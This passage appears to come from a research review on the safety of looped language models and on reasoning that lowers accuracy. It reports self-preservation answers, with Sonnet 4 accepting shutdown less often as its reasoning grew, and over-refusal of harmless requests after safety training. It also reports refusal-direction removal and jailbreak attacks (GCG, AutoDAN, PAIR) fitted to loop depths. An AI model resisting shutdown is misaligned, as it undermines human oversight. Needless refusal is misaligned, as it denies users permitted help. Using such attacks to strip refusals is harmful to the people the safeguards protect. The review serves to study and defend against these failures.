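Two interventions tested whether the direction causes refusals. Removing it from Ouro-1.4B at full depth cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%. Refusals of harmless requests fell only from 15% to 5%, so the edit did not simply suppress all refusals. Adding the direction to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91%, and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. A random direction of the same length had a much smaller effect on the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

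Removing this direction worked cleanly in only one model, though, and adding it worked cleanly only in a different one. After the removal, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still refused 75% of harmful requests and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking 89%, so most of their refusals don't depend on this direction alone. Adding it at one loop to Ouro-1.4B or Ouro-2.6B-Thinking raised refusals of both kinds of request by similar amounts. The evidence that harm is readable early is consistent across the models, but it doesn't yet fully explain what the missing loops supply.

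### Why the exit gate does not protect the model

Ouro has a built-in halting rule that might be expected to give difficult requests more loops. After loop $j$, a small exit gate outputs a stopping probability $\lambda_j$. The model stops at the first loop $k$ for which

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1 - \lambda_j) \ge q$$

where the operator sets the threshold $q$. A low threshold makes the model stop sooner.

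Zhu and colleagues train this gate on how well the model predicts the next token. In a dedicated stage, the gate learns to continue when another loop lowers the prediction error by more than a small amount, and to stop otherwise. This training signal does not reward extra computation on requests the model should refuse.

Azizi and colleagues found that the gate does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. At the lowest threshold, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking used an average of 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference did not exceed 0.06 loops in any model or setting.

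The gate can still preserve refusals without detecting harm. On Ouro-1.4B, it achieved a refusal gap of 0.703 with 46% of the full computation, almost the same as the 0.712 at full depth. Running a fixed number of loops with the same amount of computation would give about 0.466. On the two Thinking models, however, the gate did no better than a fixed depth, so it fails as a general safeguard. The paper's summary, that neither of the run-time repairs it tested helps, leaves out the improvement on Ouro-1.4B.

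The other repair is to choose a depth for each request. Oracle stopping raises Ouro-1.4B's refusal gap to 0.896 with an average of 1.5 loops, so choosing the depth well could improve the gap substantially.

This oracle can also be used to count reversals. It is right about a request whenever the model is right at any depth, so it beats the full-depth model only on requests that the model handled correctly at an earlier depth and wrongly at four loops. The reversal rates for harmful and harmless requests add up to 18 percentage points on Ouro-1.4B, 11 on Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 8 on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Some of these reversals are probably spurious, because the calculation includes garbled replies and the oracle gets credit when one of the four depths is right by chance. Still, extra loops seem to reverse some correct decisions even where they improve the average.

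A realistic rule would have to find those cases without seeing the outcomes. Azizi and colleagues tried a second oracle that knows whether each request is harmful, but must use one depth for all the harmful requests and one for all the harmless ones. On Ouro-1.4B, its refusal gap stayed between 0.060 below and 0.111 above that of a single depth for everything. The right depth varies from one request to the next within each group, so knowing the group is of little use. (A system that could identify harmful requests that reliably could also just refuse them.)

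### Training at random depths

Standard safety training corrects only the model's output after its last loop, so it doesn't require refusal to work at earlier loops. Azizi and colleagues instead picked a loop at random for each training example and corrected the output there. They compared this method with standard training and with a version that weighted the loops by the exit gate's probabilities. All three methods used the same examples, including 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, and trained small add-on weights while keeping the original model frozen.

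| Training of Ouro-1.4B | Harmful compliance, 1 loop | Over-refusal, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 0.737 |
| Last loop only | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 0.741 |
| Weighted by exit gate | 0.9% | 92.6% | 0.066 | 0.737 |
| Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 0.797 |

All three methods nearly eliminated harmful compliance at one loop, but largely by making the models refuse more requests of every kind. Random-loop training increased this general refusal the least. Its advantage held across three training runs with different random seeds, with a refusal gap at one loop of 0.371 to 0.520, compared with 0.024 to 0.118 for standard training.

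A model that refuses 58.5% of harmless requests is not much use. The model is more practical at two loops, where it complies with 1.2% of harmful requests and refuses 27.5% of harmless ones, up from 15.1% before training. Maths accuracy at full depth was 78.3% both before training and after the first run, but it averaged 75.0% over the three seeds, so training may reduce it slightly.

On Huginn, random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at every depth from one loop to 32. But at one loop the refusal gap was only 0.003, so the model no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. At four loops, random-loop training had lower harmful compliance than standard training (4.0% against 19.4%) but also a smaller refusal gap (0.379 against 0.453). Much of the gain therefore looks like greater caution toward all requests.

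### Adversarial prompts can reverse the trend

In the results so far, more loops have meant safer replies on average. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* that this can change when someone tries to get past a model's refusals. They combined requests from four test sets with three known attack methods (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR), built separate attack prompts against each of Ouro's four depths, and tried every prompt at all four. The table shows the percentage of replies that a classifier labelled harmful. DPO is a common training method that teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, and SafeBridge is the paper's own method.

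| Model and training | Requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, as released | Plain | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| | Adversarial | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B, DPO | Plain | 33.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 26.5 |
| | Adversarial | 19.2 | 2.7 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| Ouro-1.4B, SafeBridge | Plain | 15.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| | Adversarial | 12.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
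| Ouro-2.6B, as released | Plain | 41.1 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| | Adversarial | 48.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B, DPO | Plain | 43.9 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 54.3 |
| | Adversarial | 33.5 | 47.0 | 61.6 | 37.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B, SafeBridge | Plain | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| | Adversarial | 14.1 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

The most striking result is from Ouro-1.4B after DPO, which gave harmful replies under attack 2.7% of the time at two loops and 35.4% at four. Much of its safety at two loops seems to come from refusing too readily, since it also refused 63.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest at two loops, compared with 1.6% at four. This makes the rise in harmful replies weaker evidence that further computation overturns a safe early judgment. However, on OR-Bench-Hard, a different set of harmless prompts, it refused only 9.2% at two loops.

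The way these models write may also contribute to the late rise. Before DPO, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them to outline an intended answer and then check whether the outline is safe. In one transcript, the model at four loops outlines a harmful answer, identifies it as breaking the rules, and refuses. The classifier still counted the reply as harmful because it contained the outline. This could help explain why Ouro-2.6B's rate of harmful replies to plain requests at four loops rose from 28.3% to 68.8% after this fine-tuning, which was meant to make it safer.

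That explanation can't account for the released models, which never received the fine-tuning. Under attack, Ouro-1.4B gave harmful replies 29.9% of the time at one loop and about 61% at three or four. Some of this rise probably reflects greater ability, since a model that can barely answer questions can't give much harmful help. Zhu and colleagues report that its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU rises from 41% at one loop to 60% at two and 67% at three. But from two loops to three, the rate of harmful replies rose by 13 percentage points under attack and fell by 12 for plain requests, and greater ability alone would not move the two rates in opposite directions.

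Azizi and colleagues saw no such reversal when they tried three standard jailbreak templates. Under the most effective one, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking complied with 83.0% of harmful requests at one loop, 77.6% at two and 71.7% at four, so more loops still reduced compliance, but not by much. Azizi and colleagues used fixed templates on Thinking models, whereas Wang and colleagues fitted their prompts to particular depths of the base models. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and neither study separates the two.

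An attack built for one depth also works at others. On Ouro-2.6B after DPO, prompts built against two loops succeeded 66.2% of the time when the model ran three loops, slightly more often than prompts built against three loops (63.2%). Keeping the number of loops secret would therefore offer little protection.

### SafeBridge

Wang and colleagues designed SafeBridge to make the later loops as cautious as the second one. It increases the number of parameters by about 0.02%. Some of the new parameters rescale and shift each layer's output, with separate values for loops two, three and four, so that training can adjust one loop without changing the others in the same way. The rest form a bridge that passes a copy of the state after loop two directly to later loops, and the model learns how much of it to pass. The bridge runs to loops three and four in Ouro-1.4B, but only to loop three in Ouro-2.6B.

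The training uses pairs of replies with a label for whether each reply is safe. For a reply $y$ to a request $x$, the safety score at loop $k$ is

$$q_k(y) = s\,\beta \left[\log \pi^{(k)}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(k)}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi^{(k)}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the reply at loop $k$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(k)}$ is the same probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for a safe reply and $-1$ for an unsafe one, so the score rises when safe replies become more likely or unsafe ones less likely. Training raises the scores at loops two to four, with extra weight on whichever loop is doing worst. To discourage reversals, it also penalizes any fall in the score from one loop to the next.

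Averaged over all attacks and depths, the rate of harmful replies was 21.1% with DPO and 4.6% with SafeBridge on Ouro-1.4B, and 44.9% and 9.9% on Ouro-2.6B. Attackers succeed more often if they can try several prompts. With SafeBridge, at least one of four versions of a PAIR prompt produced a harmful reply for 8.4% of requests on the smaller model and 24.3% on the larger. The SafeBridge models scored slightly higher than the released models on maths, knowledge and programming tests.

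The paper also measures reversals directly, as the share of comparisons in which an attack failed at one loop and succeeded at the next. On Ouro-1.4B with SafeBridge, this happened in 1.8% of comparisons between loops two and three or loops three and four, versus 7.2% without the bridge.

SafeBridge has two limits. At one loop, which it doesn't train directly, the models still gave harmful replies to 15.0% and 16.7% of plain requests. At two loops, the smaller model refused 51.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, so the bridge carries forward a state from a loop that refuses far too much. At four loops, the same model refused 6.0% of those prompts, less than the released model's 10.0%. On OR-Bench-Hard, it refused more than the released model at every depth.

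Training every loop is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues also applied DPO to all four loops and got no improvement over ordinary DPO. The training examples may explain why random-loop training succeeded and this did not. Azizi and colleagues trained on explicit refusals, whereas both replies are unsafe in 44% of Wang and colleagues' preference pairs. Learning to favour the better of two unsafe replies does not teach a model to refuse. Removing the part of SafeBridge that uses the safety labels raised harmful replies on JailbreakBench from 4.4% to 20.8%, the largest change from removing any component.

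### Beyond the trained number of loops

Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking the 330 harmful prompts of HEx-PHI at one to eight loops and had GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Replies became safer as the number of loops rose, even past the four loops used in training. At four loops, only 0.9% of the smaller model's replies and 0.3% of the larger model's received a 5.

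They also plotted Ouro-1.4B's internal states along their two main axes of variation. Harmful and harmless requests moved further apart as the loops went on, and most of the requests that drew unsafe replies lay near the border between the groups. The gradual separation is compatible with the high probe scores after one loop, because a probe can detect a faint difference in any direction, while the plot shows only the two directions in which the states vary most.

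The improvement past four loops is harder to interpret because the models' ability declines there. Better ratings of replies to harmful prompts could reflect sounder judgment, a greater readiness to refuse, or the decline itself. In the same paper, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's accuracy on OlympiadBench mathematics was 76.4% at four loops, 57.6% at seven and 39.3% at eight. The base models lost much less. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on MMLU, for example, fell from 67.5% at four loops to 64.5% at eight.

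Liu and colleagues pushed the base models further.

| Model | Test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | TriviaQA | 44.0 | 35.8 | 16.7 |
| Ouro-1.4B | MMLU | 68.3 | 64.6 | 53.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B | TriviaQA | 53.1 | 48.9 | 35.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | MMLU | 73.7 | 70.7 | 65.2 |

They propose two causes. On hard problems, the first loop makes nearly the whole change to the state, and if that change is wrong, later loops rarely repair it. On easier questions, the state keeps drifting and can leave a region that gives the right answer. The direct evidence is thin, since it comes largely from plots of how the state moves on a handful of examples. A repair based on the diagnosis lends it more weight. Liu and colleagues froze the model and added small modules that change each step to

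$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \eta_k \hat{\Delta}_k$$

where $\hat{\Delta}_k$ is the loop's original change to the state after a learned correction and a cap on its size, and $\eta_k$ is a learned factor between 0 and 2. With these modules, Ouro-1.4B scored about 43.4% on TriviaQA at four, eight and 16 loops alike. On MMLU it held steady at around 66%, slightly below the released model's best score.

The drift may occur because training never requires a model to keep its answer. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small looped networks to follow a table of rules through 32 steps and report the final state. When training checked only the answer to the last step, at loop 32, where it first appears, accuracy fell from 100% at that loop to 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. When each training example instead checked a randomly chosen step,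 the networks had to keep earlier answers until the end, and accuracy at loop 64 was 99.8%. Varying the number of loops during training also helped, giving 97.9% accuracy at loop 64.

This is a toy task, but the remedy resembles random-loop safety training in that a model behaves more reliably at depths its training covered. In the same paper, freezing each part of the state as soon as its answer became readable cut accuracy to between 4% and 6%, which is a reason for caution about halting probes in iterative models.

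### When more loops make a model safer

On plain requests, running all four loops is usually at least as safe as running one, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test. Both October 2026 studies tested Ouro-1.4B as released. In Azizi and colleagues' test, harmful compliance fell from 27.0% at one loop to 7.9% at four. In Wang and colleagues' test, it fell only from 25.9% to 24.4%, after peaking at two loops. The two tests used different requests, judges and filtering. Fine-tuning can change this pattern. After DPO, Ouro-2.6B was safest at two loops and least safe at four.

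Under attacks fitted to the model, the direction often reverses, and harmful replies become more common with depth. Stopping early is most attractive in these cases, though the shallow settings with the lowest rates of harmful replies have other defects. The released Ouro-1.4B resists attacks best at one loop, where it also fails most ordinary questions, and the DPO version resists best at two loops, where it refuses most of XSTest's safe prompts. Of the remedies tested so far, training across several depths has worked better than any rule for choosing when to stop.

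## Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A reasoning model can lose a correct answer in its written chain of thought as well as in its layers or loops. Longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems, but Gema and colleagues built tasks on which they expected it to hurt. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling in test-time compute" for performance that falls as a model spends more computation on answering. The study covered nine models from 2025: three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), and three with public weights (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1).

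### Requested length and natural length

In the controlled set-up, the experimenters stated a reasoning budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt, added a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told the model in capitals to use all of its thinking tokens. For a budget of zero, they switched off Claude's thinking mode and gave the open models an empty block of reasoning. They plotted the average accuracy of all replies under each budget against the average length. Reasoning can't be switched off in OpenAI's models, so the experimenters ran them at low, medium and high effort. The results for these models therefore can't show whether the first stretch of reasoning lowers accuracy.

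In the natural set-up, the experimenters prompted only for step-by-step thinking. They ranked five replies to each question by length, then averaged accuracy across questions at each rank, from shortest to longest.

The two set-ups can give different results because each has its own weakness. Telling a model to use up 16,384 tokens may itself suggest that a question is harder than it looks. In the natural set-up, longer reasoning may be a symptom of an error rather than its cause, and there is no condition without reasoning. To check the effect of the wording, Gema and colleagues added a "cautioned" set-up, in which the model is given the same budgets but told that it needn't use them up.

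### Counting two objects

The counting questions follow the apple and orange example but use other pairs, such as a cat and a dog, so the answer is always 2. Each contains one to five distractors, either statements with numbers or snippets of Python code. There are 2,500 questions for each kind of distractor.

With numerical distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% in both set-ups. R1's accuracy fell much further in the natural set-up, from 70% on its shortest replies to 30% on its longest when there were five distractors. It showed no such fall in the controlled set-up. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, perhaps partly because it wrote much less.

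The models ranked differently with code. Under the controlled set-up, Opus 4 fell from near-perfect accuracy to about 80%, R1 hardly changed, and o3 improved with more effort. But o3 was still less accurate than Opus 4 after its decline, so improving with more effort doesn't mean a model handles the distractors better.

In one published example, Opus 4 reached the right answer early and then abandoned it. The prompt mentions a board game and a video game, a 13% probability that they are imported, a friend's opinion that there are probably no more than 38 games, and another that the number is probably even. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the model wrote early on that it was overcomplicating the problem and that the total was two. It went back to the percentages, arrived at two again, and went back once more. Its final answer was 26, because 13 times 2 is even and less than 38.

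With thinking switched off, Opus 4 answered 2, but it still wrote a short analysis in its visible reply, dismissing each distractor. At least in this case, the comparison was between brief and very long reasoning.

Gema and colleagues suggest that the models tend to use everything in the prompt, which makes sense for exam questions, where the numbers are usually relevant. This tendency would explain why the type of distractor matters. When the distractors were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases, or what other language models would answer, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points in the three models tested, since such remarks give a model little to calculate with.

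The artificial wording of the questions doesn't seem to cause the decline. For the published version of the paper, Gema and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 questions with five natural-sounding distractors each, and Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still lost accuracy as their reasoning budgets grew. One distractor was enough to lower Sonnet 3.7's accuracy, but accuracy fell for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 only when there were several.

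### Trivial questions that resemble famous ones

Another set contains 812 questions worded like well-known puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of $n$ share a birthday, and the task is to give the number of rooms, which is 1.

Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on questions that resembled well-known puzzles as they reasoned for longer. They typically began by naming the puzzle, then applied its complicated solution to a question that only resembled it. Gema and colleagues think this suggests that training may reward recognizing a known problem over reading the question.

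The paper's best evidence is that adding distractors tended to raise accuracy in the controlled set-up, most of all for o3. Extra sentences would normally make a question harder, but here they may also disguise the famous puzzle and so keep the model from applying its memorized solution. This remains an inference for o3, because OpenAI doesn't reveal that model's reasoning. In the natural set-up, o3's accuracy changed little with reasoning length, so the familiar framing seems to mislead it from the start rather than make it abandon a right answer along the way.

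### Predicting grades from habits

The grade task uses real survey data. The model sees a student's daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and social life, along with a stress level, and predicts a grade from 0 to 10. Gema and colleagues tested 500 students, giving the model no worked examples, eight, or 16. A worked example is the record of another student with the grade included. (The paper calls its error measure root mean square error. According to its appendix, though, it takes the root for each student before averaging, which gives the average absolute error.)

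In the controlled set-up without examples, the predictions of Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse as the reasoning budget grew. To find out why, Gema and colleagues correlated the predicted grades with each habit. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that one falls as the other rises. The results for Opus 4 follow.

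| Correlation with | Real grades | Predicted, no reasoning | Predicted, smallest budget | Predicted, largest budget | Predicted, largest budget and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Real grade | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

As Opus 4 reasoned more, its predictions depended less on study, which matters most, and more on sleep, which hardly matters in this dataset. But most of the shift came with the smallest reasoning budget, so turning reasoning on did more harm than extending it.

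The paper groups stress with sleep as a plausible but misleading feature, yet students under high stress had better grades (a correlation of 0.53), presumably because they studied more. Opus 4's predictions were almost unrelated to high stress without reasoning (0.06), but at the largest budget it wrongly predicted lower grades for stressed students (−0.27).

The reasoning often looks sensible. One student, whose grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning and 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens. With 16,384 tokens it predicted 5, reasoning that so much exercise and so little sleep must leave the student exhausted. Nothing in the prompt contradicted this theory, and the model had more time to develop it when it thought for longer.

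Worked examples gave the models the evidence they lacked. Given 16 examples, Opus 4 looked for the students most like the one in question and adjusted their grades slightly. For a woman who studied 9.5 hours a day under high stress, it found another who studied 9.4 hours and had a grade of 8.98, and predicted 8.9. The real grade was 8.98. All nine models made smaller errors with examples, and reasoning length stopped affecting accuracy for all but o3-mini, which still became less accurate as it reasoned longer.

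Telling the models what matters was much less effective. Gema and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that study hours, or "time investment", is often the strongest predictor of results. Every model still got worse with more reasoning except Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, which were less accurate anyway. The models now focused on study hours and neglected everything else. The added sentence gave them no measure of how much study hours matter, which they could have estimated from examples of real students and their grades.

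Examples can also mislead a model, because it copies whatever pattern they contain. In one version of the task, Gema and colleagues arranged the data so that students who studied more had better grades overall but worse grades within each subgroup. The average error was 0.2 to 0.25 with examples from the right subgroup and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from a different one. The higher error stayed in that range whether the models wrote 100 tokens or 20,000, so longer reasoning didn't help them notice that the examples were unsuitable.

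### Logic-grid puzzles

The last main task is a set of 200 logic-grid puzzles, often called zebra puzzles. Between five and eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite drink and so on, and a long list of clues determines who has what. Unlike the counting questions, these puzzles need much reasoning. Gema and colleagues estimate that filling the largest grid takes at least 6,400 tokens, at about 100 for each of its 64 cells.

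In the natural set-up, all nine models did worse on their longer replies. In the controlled set-up, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and o3-mini solved more puzzles with larger budgets, and the other five showed no clear trend. The paper's main text describes a pronounced decline for R1 in the controlled set-up, but its summary table and appendix do not. The abstract's claim that all models have difficulty maintaining focus on such tasks is true only of the natural set-up.

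Of two replies to the same puzzle, the shorter used 6,205 tokens and correctly placed a football fan at position 8, while the longer used 21,774 tokens and wrongly placed the fan at position 5. In the longer reply, the model tried the right arrangement, with a squash player at position 6 and someone who likes fishing at position 7. It rejected this arrangement because the person at position 6 already liked dancing and the person at position 7 already played tennis. Everyone in the puzzle has both a hobby and a sport, so there was no conflict. The model had mixed up the two categories, and it spent thousands of tokens trying to resolve the contradictions this seemed to create.

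### Whether length causes the errors

One reader of a forum post by Gema and colleagues objected that confusion might cause both long replies and errors. Long replies would then be less accurate even if length did no harm.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that each reply has a 30% chance of becoming confused. Confused replies are always wrong and always longer than clear ones, and clear replies are always right. Of five replies to a question, the shortest is wrong only if all five are confused, and the longest is right only if none is:

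$$P(\text{shortest right}) = 1 - 0.3^5 \approx 99.8\% \qquad P(\text{longest right}) = 0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

In this example, accuracy falls by more than 80 points from the shortest replies to the longest, although length has no effect on accuracy. Real replies don't divide so neatly, but ranking them by length can still produce a steep decline that length didn't cause.

The reader raised this objection against the controlled set-up, but it mostly doesn't apply there, because the experimenters chose the budgets and averaged all the replies under each one, whatever their length. It does apply to the natural set-up, and the paper's summary table suggests that it matters there. The table counts a change as a fall or a rise only if it exceeds two percentage points of accuracy, or 0.05 in the error on grades, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. The figures below are the number of models, out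 of nine, that showed each trend.

| Task | Controlled: worse with length | Controlled: better with length | Natural: worse with length | Natural: better with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
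| **Total out of 45** | **11** | **11** | **21** | **0** |

When the experimenters set the length, more reasoning helped as often as it hurt, even on tasks they had designed to make it hurt. When they let the length vary naturally, longer replies were never clearly better. Much of this difference comes from the puzzles, where the results fit the explanation that models write more when confused. A larger budget gives a model more room to solve a hard puzzle, but among replies to the same puzzle, the longer ones tend to be those where the reasoning went wrong.

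Gema and colleagues offer another explanation, that an explicit budget may discourage undirected exploration. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also reports that shorter replies are more accurate on average. It cites a suggestion by Muennighoff and colleagues that short replies come from models that start on the right path, while long ones come from models trying to recover from a bad start. But it also cites cases in which a model had the right answer, checked it, and then abandoned it. Telling these cases apart requires forcing the model to answer before it finishes reasoning, because the final length is the same in both.

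The Claude models' decline on counting with numerical distractors is therefore the strongest evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. It appears in the controlled, natural and cautioned set-ups, so neither confusion nor the instruction to use every token can easily explain all of it. R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most dramatic figure in the study but much weaker evidence, because it appears only when the replies are ranked by length.

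The differences between model families are also clearest in the controlled results. All three Claude models got worse on both counting tasks, and none of the OpenAI models did. Qwen3-32B improved on numerical distractors and on grades.

On established tests, more reasoning did little harm to accuracy. Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 held their accuracy on four sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which adds irrelevant sentences. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems whatever the budget, so the results provide little evidence about very long reasoning. The same models were also tested on nine tasks on which earlier research had found that larger models do worse than smaller ones. Their accuracy mostly held steady or rose with more reasoning. One exception was a task that asks for an unexpected ending to a familiar phrase. Sonnet 4 did worse on this task with reasoning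 than without it, but longer reasoning did not lower its accuracy further.

### Accepting shutdown

The study also tested safety with 15 multiple-choice questionnaires that Perez and colleagues published in 2023. One of them, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being switched off. In a typical question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model is asked whether it is okay with that. Gema and colleagues count acceptance as the safe answer.

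In the controlled set-up, Sonnet 4's acceptance fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's stayed at 71 to 72%. Most results on the other questionnaires, which cover topics such as seeking power or accepting changes to one's goals, were flat or noisy. Several models gave fewer safe answers about accepting changes once they began to reason, but further reasoning made little difference.

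The experimenters singled out this questionnaire because its trends were clear, and with 15 questionnaires and nine models they had 135 chances to find a clear trend. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the 13-point fall, which is more than five times the standard error of the difference between two percentages based on 953 questions (about 2.3 points). A better reason for caution is that only Sonnet 4 declined consistently.

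What changed in Sonnet 4 is less clear. Without reasoning, the model tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With the largest reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop existing or to lose the chance to help people. Reasoning may have produced a preference, brought out one the model already had, or only changed how the model described itself.

The published replies fit the last reading best. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, Sonnet 4 accepted being unplugged because users would get better help, though it mentioned that it might have some preference for continued existence. With 16,384 tokens, it first chose acceptance for the same reason, then decided that the question was about how it felt, not what would be best, and switched to the other answer. Both replies contain the same reservation, but the model gave it more weight in the longer one because it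 had reinterpreted the question.

The format magnifies such changes because it offers only two options. A model that is unsure whether it has feelings must still choose one, so a slight shift in emphasis can turn a safe answer into an unsafe one. Gema and colleagues note that Sonnet 4 often expressed doubt about whether its preference was real or a "simulated response", and they regard this as less concerning than other forms of self-preservation. They also suggest that longer reasoning may surface the model's subjective preferences, but a questionnaire can't establish that. An experiment would have to give the model a way to avoid shutdown and test whether longer reasoning made it more likely to use it.

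Counting the change as a reversal also assumes that the early answer was better. Acceptance is safer, but if the model does have something like a preference, the flat denial was the less honest reply.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models from 2025 on 11 existing datasets, adding irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories, or misleading passages written to resemble the question. The misleading passages lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 48.0, and that of an updated DeepSeek R1 from 72.4 to 47.6.

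Lee and colleagues also ranked five replies by length, with and without distractors, and found that accuracy declined with length when distractors were present. This supports the idea that distractors make long reasoning go wrong, and the material was much more realistic than the question about two pieces of fruit. But as before, the ranking doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the errors, because a distractor can also confuse a model and so lengthen its reply.

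Their attempted remedy, like the worked examples in the grade task, directs the model to the relevant evidence. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward for picking out the useful information in its reasoning. With irrelevant documents in the prompt, its average score rose from 35.7 to 55.5, compared with 38.1 when they rewarded only right answers.

Tests of newer models on other tasks show few clear declines. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) deals with words such as "this" or "here", whose meaning depends on context. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives each type of case equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each scored lower after one increase in effort, but the scores of the first two varied by less than 0.025 across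 all settings.

Extra reasoning changed accuracy little on the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026). GPT-5.5 improved from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly 100 times the cost, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost.

Reasoning can even help a great deal with counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count up to 20 target items scattered through a passage of up to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 comparisons. If a model has a probability $\gamma_L$ of making an error on each item in a passage of length $L$, its chance of counting all $N$ items correctly is roughly

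$$(1 - \gamma_L)^N$$

With an error rate of 2% per item, a model would get the right total for 20 items only about 67% of the time, so going through them carefully one at a time helps. But in the questions about a cat and a dog, the first sentence already contains the answer, so a model that keeps reasoning has only the distractors left to consider.

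## How often a reasoning model abandons a correct answer

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can show whether a long, wrong reply lost a right answer or never had one. Two 2026 studies used this method, and their results seem to conflict. In June, Caldarella and colleagues found that models that reason about images had the right answer but ended with a wrong one on about 10% of all questions. Text-only models did so on a third of questions from a maths competition. In November, Zhou and colleagues, in *Conserved Verdicts*, continued a small model's reasoning from 379 points at which it already had the right answer. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

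### Stopping at the first right answer

Caldarella and colleagues tested five image-reasoning models on six sets of questions about diagrams, pictures and maths. They also tested two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on GPQA and on AIME2025, a competition for strong school students. They treated each line break in the chain of thought as the end of a step. They counted a question as a case of harmful overthinking if the model gave the right answer when forced to answer after at least one step, but its final answer was wrong.

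They compared the final answers with an oracle that stops at the first correct forced answer. The oracle succeeds whenever the model is right at any step, so its gain over the full chain always equals the rate of harmful overthinking and is not a separate finding. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at first right answer | Average steps in full chain |
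|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, AI2D (diagrams) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 | 15 |
| R1-VL, MathVerse (maths with figures) | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 46 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 126 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 177 |
| Qwen3, AIME2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 373 |
| InternS1, AIME2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 514 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 21%, but its tables show larger ones, including 33 points for both models on AIME2025. Reasoning still helped far more than it hurt on that benchmark. Qwen3 more than doubled its score by reasoning to the end, even though it abandoned a correct answer on a third of the problems.

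### Commitment, verdict and the gap between them

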